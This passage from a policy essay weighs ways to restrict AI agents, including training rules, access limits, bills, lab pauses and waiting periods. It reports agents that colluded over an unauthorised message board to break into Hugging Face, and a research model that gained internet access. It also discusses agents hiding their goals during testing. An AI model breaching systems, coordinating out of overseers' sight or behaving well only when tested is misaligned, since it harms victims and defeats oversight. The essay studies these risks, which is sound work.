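However, competition hasn't yet led to universal use of autonomous weapons. Campaigners say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but that countries have not deployed them widely. It's unclear whether caution, legal worries or technical limits explain the limited use. If the cause is mostly technical, use will spread as the weapons improve.

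### Where software agents fall

Software agents have some of the features of each technology.

| Condition | Driverless taxis in California | Autonomous weapons | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the system at work | Yes | Rarely, and autonomy itself is hard to see | Rarely, though the company that runs the model may keep records |
| Harm falls near those who can impose limits | Mostly | No, it falls mainly on the enemy | Sometimes, but victims may be in another country |
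| Investigators can show who is responsible | Usually, if the company shares its data | Often not, because armies keep secrets | Sometimes, but developer, business and user may share the blame |
| Somebody can withdraw permission | Yes, the DMV | Nobody above the most powerful countries | The company that runs the model can cut off a user, but not someone who runs a downloaded copy |

The comparison depends heavily on who uses the agent. A personal assistant that shops for millions of people is closer to the taxis, because customers notice wrong purchases, banks record them, and the company has a reputation to protect. Agents that an AI laboratory uses for its own research are closer to weapons, because few outsiders can see them and the laboratory fears falling behind its rivals. The incidents of July 2026 fall between these cases. The models were still in testing but entered other companies'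 systems, so there were victims who could complain.

A software agent can also cause harm far from the office that controls it. California could protect its residents from Waymo's freeway driving by keeping the cars off its freeways, but it couldn't keep out an agent on a server abroad in the same way. It might be able to limit what the agent could reach through Californian banks or businesses. Regulators therefore need a way to control software agents that works as well as restricting road access does for cars.

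### Autonomy without strategic awareness

The success of limits on driverless cars is only partial evidence that people could limit the systems that worry Carlsmith and Bengio. A Waymo has a great deal of autonomy, since it makes thousands of decisions without anyone's approval. But its goals concern the trip, and it models the road around it. Carlsmith's argument depends on strategic awareness, a grasp of what power over people would bring. Driving a taxi doesn't require that, and a car that misjudged a police traffic break seems to have poorly understood even what the people just ahead of it were doing.

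This makes the cars easier to control in a way the four conditions leave out. Emergency officials in California can order a company to clear an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The car has no plan that the order would disrupt. It also has no representation of the DMV, so it can't drive carefully for 50,000 miles just to get a permit.

A strategically aware agent with a lasting goal might behave well during testing in order to gain more freedom. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent would have reason to hide its goals while it was weaker than people, and hiding them would help most during testing. California's steps from safety driver to empty car to paying passengers rest on the assumption that a system behaves much the same whether or not its behaviour will earn it more freedom, which is reasonable for a taxi. But if an agent could tell a test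 from real use, a clean record over any number of miles might show only that it was careful when tested.

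## Proposals to restrict AI agents

When California barred Waymo from its freeways, it restricted what the cars could do without reducing their driving skill. Whether a government could restrict a far more capable AI in the same way depends on which of the three claims about intelligence and agency is true.

If the conceptual claim were true, and agency were part of what "intelligence" means, a law against powerful agents would be a law against very intelligent machines. No company could obey it by building a very intelligent system that only gave advice. A worried legislature could still restrict intelligence itself. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, as Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes it, comes close to this. It would ban systems that "surpass human intelligence", along with any that could overthrow a government or subvert a shutdown command. People can support such a ban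 for other reasons, such as fear of what the owner of a superhuman adviser might do with the advice. But someone who accepts the conceptual claim has few other restrictions to propose.

According to the economic-pressure reply, very capable systems have agency because people choose to train them for it, connect them to bank accounts and sell them as assistants. If so, a government could restrict those choices without limiting how capable the systems are. Agency comes in degrees, so a rule could also allow some of it, for example by letting an agent book a train but not take out a loan.

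Ordinary training may produce agency that developers did not aim for, as in Carlsmith's cases where agency arises as a byproduct. If it does, limits on deployment would restrict what a model can do but would not remove its agency. A government would have to regulate training to do that.

### Four places to act

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, when the model tries to access other people's systems, when someone sells or deploys it, or when the developer uses it internally.

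| Place | What a rule could limit | Who could enforce it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that produce lasting goals, or the training of very capable models | An agency that licenses and inspects developers | Developers in other countries |
| Access to outside systems | The websites, accounts and networks an agent can reach | The owners of those systems, and courts | Agents that pass for their users |
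| Sale and deployment | What a product may do without approval, and who pays for its mistakes | Consumer regulators, courts and insurers | Models that anyone can download and run |
| Use inside the developer | Which jobs a new model may do, and how soon | Auditors inside the company | Secrecy |

Only a rule on training can prevent agency that nobody intended. The other proposals limit what agents can do, which may be enough if the only problem is that people choose to build agents.

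### Training

Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers train a different kind of system, which they called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. They expected other people to keep building agents, so they also proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit.

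The limit on each action's probability of causing harm would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If the limit were one in 10,000, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, all just below the limit, would cause harm about once every ten days.

Such a guardrail could weaken the pressure that Gwern described, because a program can review an action much faster than a person can. It would work only if the reviewer had no goals that gave it a reason to let harmful actions through. The proposal therefore assumes that the conceptual claim is false, and that at least one practical way of training very capable systems does not produce agency. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the idea. The proposal is still a research programme, and companies are free to ignore it.

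Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary described in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models from the leading companies, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

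The act would not ban all agents, so a shopping assistant could get a licence. It focuses on behaviour that would make an agent hard to correct, which is much closer to Carlsmith's and Bengio's concerns than autonomy alone. Because it covers training as well as sale, it would still have some effect if the technical claim were true. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would make them pay for some of the harm they might do to others. In late September 2026 Khanna was planning to introduce the bill. In early December he was still urging Congress to regulate and tax AI, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

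Boddy and Joseph (*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, 2025) propose that regulators measure agency separately from intelligence and set a legal maximum for it. Regulators would examine a model's internal activity for signs of rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence towards goals. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the method on real agents, and the cap's effectiveness would depend on how accurate the measurement is.

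### Access to other people's systems

An agent that books travel or buys shoes has to use other people's websites, and many of the owners don't want it there. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race between websites and agents. Websites used to use a file to ask automated visitors to stay away, and they looked for technical signs that a visitor was a program. Newer agents control a browser in which the user has already logged in, so they are hard to tell from the user. Some sites have responded with tougher tests, others with terms of service that forbid automated access, and a few with lawsuits. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a court has issued a preliminary injunction. The standard taking shape in that case would require an agent to have permission from the website as well as from its user.

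Some commercial pressure is against agents, which counts against any simple version of the economic-pressure reply. A site funded by advertising loses money when programs read it instead of people, and its owners can block agents today without waiting for legislation. But because they do this to protect their revenue, they may turn away a harmless assistant while a dangerous one in disguise gets through.

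Pattison and colleagues argue, by contrast, that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, as long as the agent identifies itself and whoever it acts for. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner, would write something similar into law. Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to give authorised agents access on the same terms as the people they act for. Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register. Agents would have to follow their users' instructions, avoid self-dealing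 and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records.

*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the bill aims to "open up the marketplace for consumer AI agents". The bill would restrict how agents behave but would probably increase how many people use them. It assumes the adoption forecast is correct and would help to make it so, since platforms would lose most of their power to refuse agents. In return, agents would enter platforms through a separate channel, where platform owners could set security conditions and shut out any agent that broke them.

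The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. This omission is serious because companies have much less reason to limit their agents' autonomy if somebody else bears the losses. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September, Axios reported in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) that other AI bills had gained little traction in Congress that session.

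### Sale and deployment

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as people hand over more control. They rank AI agents on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs its own new code. They oppose only the top level, and want people to keep some control at the others.

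The scale classifies systems by the software developers build around a model, so the same model can sit at any level. The proposal therefore assumes that people choose how much autonomy to grant. It doesn't depend on the adoption forecast, though the forecast makes it more urgent. If training alone produced lasting goals, a model could have them even at the lowest level, and the scale would not detect them.

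"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed," a paper by Hugging Face researchers, appeals to developers but has no means of enforcement. Programming agents that write and run code have since become some of the most widely used AI products. Most of them work within limits that the user sets, but Claude Code users who approve every action automatically remove an important one. In July 2026, 17 months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

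The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House of Representatives in September 2026. The bill would let organisations use AI agents but aims to make those agents visible. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards explaining how an organisation can list every agent on its network, verify who built each one, monitor them and cut off their access. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office, federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. For most other organisations the standards would be voluntary. NIST would have a year to write them, so even if the bill had become law in December 2026, they might not have appeared until December 2027.

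Gottheimer compared the standards to licence plates, which let a police officer find out who is responsible for a car (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026)). California can enforce its limits on driverless taxis partly because people can see the cars and trace them to a company, and the bill would give software agents some of the same visibility. An organisation could withdraw an agent's permission on its own network, but nobody would have the DMV's power to withdraw it more widely. The bill also sets no limit on how much an agent may do.

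### Pauses and waiting periods

A rule on sales would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models were still in testing. Only people at OpenAI could have stopped it beforehand. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that, according to the evaluation group METR, over 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to plan the attack, sharing more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents carried it out.

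OpenAI paused the training of its models afterwards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then resumed training these models without live internet access. Both pauses were responses to incidents, and OpenAI alone decided when they began and ended.

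Anthropic's measures came before any particular incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November he outlined legislation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

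As an experiment, Anthropic will observe a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. A passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

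The waiting period restricts how a developer uses a model as an agent internally. Staff may use the model for other work, but not to help build its successor. The rule depends only on the company being able to keep a capable model away from one kind of job, so it would work the same way whether the model's agency came from the developer's choices or arose unintentionally. The pretraining delay postpones more capable models but does not limit what existing agents may do.

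In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. All these estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout the years of rapid progress.

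| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The gains are small because research continues with the previous model. Suppose that model makes research s₀ times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it s₁ times as fast. A wait of w days then costs

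$$w\left(1-\frac{s_0}{s_1}\right)$$

days of progress. If the old model speeds research up fivefold and the new one sixfold, a 14-day wait costs only 2.3 days. If the new model is twice as fast as the old one, the wait costs 7. The loss recurs with every new model, and slower research postpones all the later models too, so the totals in the table are longer than this. A waiting period also gains more time when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when extra time would be most useful.

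Lifland put the gain from Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead over its rivals while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. If the extra work on security and alignment succeeds, the delay will have been worth more than Lifland's estimate.

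The philosophical disagreement about agency doesn't affect these numbers much, but Amodei's own standard does. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier statement that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. At the same rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, because the 60-day wait gains less per day than the 14-day one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when he thinks the driver should stop.

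### Rivals who do not comply

Many opponents of a pause say that rivals will carry on developing AI. Lawler, who sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act, said "a pause is not a safeguard", and that if the United States slows down while others speed up, "we get someone else's AI". These opponents use the economic-pressure reply, which is usually given as a reason to fear agents, to argue against restricting them.

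A simple game shows what is right about the economic-pressure reply. Two laboratories each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers, invented for illustration, represent how good each outcome is for laboratory A. The game is symmetric, so the same numbers apply to laboratory B with the roles reversed.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

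A gains 1 by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Now suppose a law imposes a penalty worth 2 on any laboratory that races. Racing then gives A 2 instead of 4 if B holds back, and −1 instead of 1 if B races, so A does better by holding back in either case. A modest penalty on both laboratories therefore removes the pressure that led each, acting alone, to race.

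*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Competition can also reward restraint. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this would make holding back somewhat more valuable. Amodei has an interest in the story, since it supports his company's strategy of competing at the frontier. The effect is plausible where a practice is easy to adopt and skilled staff are scarce, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of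 progress.

A law can impose the penalty only on companies within its reach, and no authority has power over both the United States and China. Khanna wants a verified agreement between the two countries, with a global pause on self-improving AI, mandatory kill switches and mandatory audits, but he told the December hearing that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" under President Trump. Axios reported in September that American officials were pressing other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

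How much this matters depends on how long a delay has to be. A country can slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 126 days gained by a 60-day wait might fit within such a lead, but an extra year or two would not. Export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei supports, could lengthen the lead and allow a longer delay.

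Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long a slowdown should last. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligent AI safe. He therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed set on racing, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

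Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project have proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). They think people can postpone it but not prevent it. On that view, the value of a successful restriction depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Turning a tool into an agent

Even if developers sold only tools, users could turn them into agents by running them in a loop that carries out each answer and asks for the next, as Tallinn and later Bengio and colleagues warned. So a rule that applied only to developers would achieve little.

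But the loop needs something to act on, such as an email account, a bank or a computer network, and the owners can refuse access. If the tool runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also watch for accounts that send thousands of consecutive requests for the next step. Neither protection is complete, and the second disappears once people can download the model. Khanna complained at the hearing that China's freely downloadable models have far fewer constraints than American ones. Any policy that relies on selling only tools must therefore include some control over who can obtain the most capable models.

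Rules can also apply to whoever assembles the loop, just as the law requires car drivers to have a licence instead of leaving all responsibility to engine makers. Mitchell and her colleagues' scale suits such rules because it ranks the whole system.

A harder problem is that if the law required human approval and set no other condition, a firm under competitive pressure could comply by hiring people who approve every action. Someone who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. A limit on how many approvals one person may give in a day would make the approval more meaningful, but it would also make compliance more expensive, which would increase the pressure to evade the requirement.

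Anyone who makes this objection also concedes that agency in these systems comes from a human decision. If tools become agents only when someone adds a loop, the law can address that person. The technical claim is a bigger obstacle to restriction, because it leaves only the people who train the models for the law to address.

### Use behind closed doors

Restrictions on products don't apply to a model that its developer never releases, and the developer may have the strongest motive to let it act. Congressman George Whitesides's office says that laboratories increasingly use their own AI systems to write code and run experiments, and that the most advanced of these systems are not always public. It also says the US government has no reliable way to track how fast these internal abilities are growing. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would give regulators information about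 how capable AI systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, but it would not impose any limits.

The July break-in shows how much public knowledge of such incidents depends on outsiders noticing them. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a swarm of agents had got into its systems, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own. If the agents had done similar damage only inside OpenAI's network, no independent victim could have announced it.

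The usual proposal is to put independent people inside the laboratories. Khanna's auditors would report to a federal agency. Amodei wants companies to admit "embedded evaluators" with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Amodei would also let the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these measures, including the power to block, but expects people to dispute the judgements because the science of assessing such risks is so poor.

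Even an auditor with full access would find the 14-day waiting period hard to check. Amodei describes AI's contribution to AI research as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without any human involvement. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug during the waiting period may or may not be improving the next model. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which may be easier to audit because an inspector can measure a project's computing use without deciding what a particular piece of code was for.

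### Is the pressure irresistible?

Defenders of the economic-pressure reply face a dilemma with all these proposals. If the pressure to build agents is irresistible, no restriction will hold, so recommending one is pointless. If people can resist it, they may not build dangerous agents, and the argument for catastrophe loses the certainty it seemed to gain from the reply. Calling powerful agents inevitable while campaigning for a ban therefore seems contradictory.

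The contradiction disappears if the forecast describes what will happen without intervention. An engineer can predict that a river will flood a town unless somebody raises the banks, and also ask for higher banks. If the banks are raised and the town doesn't flood, that would not prove the engineer wrong. Similarly, companies acting separately may be unable to resist the pressure, but a law that applies to all of them could remove it, as the penalty did in the game.

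The forecast then has to come with two other estimates. Let f be the probability that people build dangerous agents if nobody intervenes, q the probability that governments adopt a serious restriction, and e the probability that people build such agents despite it. The overall probability is

$$P=(1-q)f+qe$$

Suppose the chance of dangerous agents is 90 per cent without a serious restriction and 20 per cent with one, and the chance of such a restriction is 30 per cent. The overall chance of dangerous agents is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent. If campaigners doubled the chance of a serious restriction to 60 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 48 per cent. So a person can consistently think that dangerous agents are very likely without a law, still more likely than not overall, and well worth trying to prevent.

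"Irresistible" could mean that q is close to zero, because no government will act, or that e is close to f, because action would make no difference. Congress's record in 2026 suggests that q is low for strong American laws in the near future. What happened to Cruise suggests that e can be low where a regulator can see violations and withdraw permission. The stalemate over autonomous weapons suggests that e can be high between rival armies. Nobody has yet tried a strong restriction on software agents, so any estimate of e for them is mostly a guess.

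The pauses are weak evidence that companies can resist the economic pressure to some extent. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks in a race it describes as very close, though no law required it to. But a delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days shows very little about whether a company would accept one long enough to matter. The pauses also don't show that any company would give up agents altogether, since OpenAI launched Dots around the time of its second pause and widened access to them afterwards.

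Defenders who make the forecast conditional can no longer say, as Gwern did in places, that some people will inevitably choose agents, unless they argue that every restriction would fail. Their probability of catastrophe must also account for the chance that governments act, which lowers it in the same way as any other reduction in the probability of Carlsmith's premise about incentives.

The conditional reading is also awkward for some critics. Anyone who dismisses the risk because society can always regulate agents is relying on a high q and a low e. If they also oppose the regulation, they are arguing for a lower q and weakening their own reason for dismissing the risk. Lawler's position is more consistent, since he wants controls on the agents that organisations deploy and objects to slowing development. But it depends on his controls working against agents much more capable than those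 of 2026, and if they don't, he has already rejected slowing development as an alternative.
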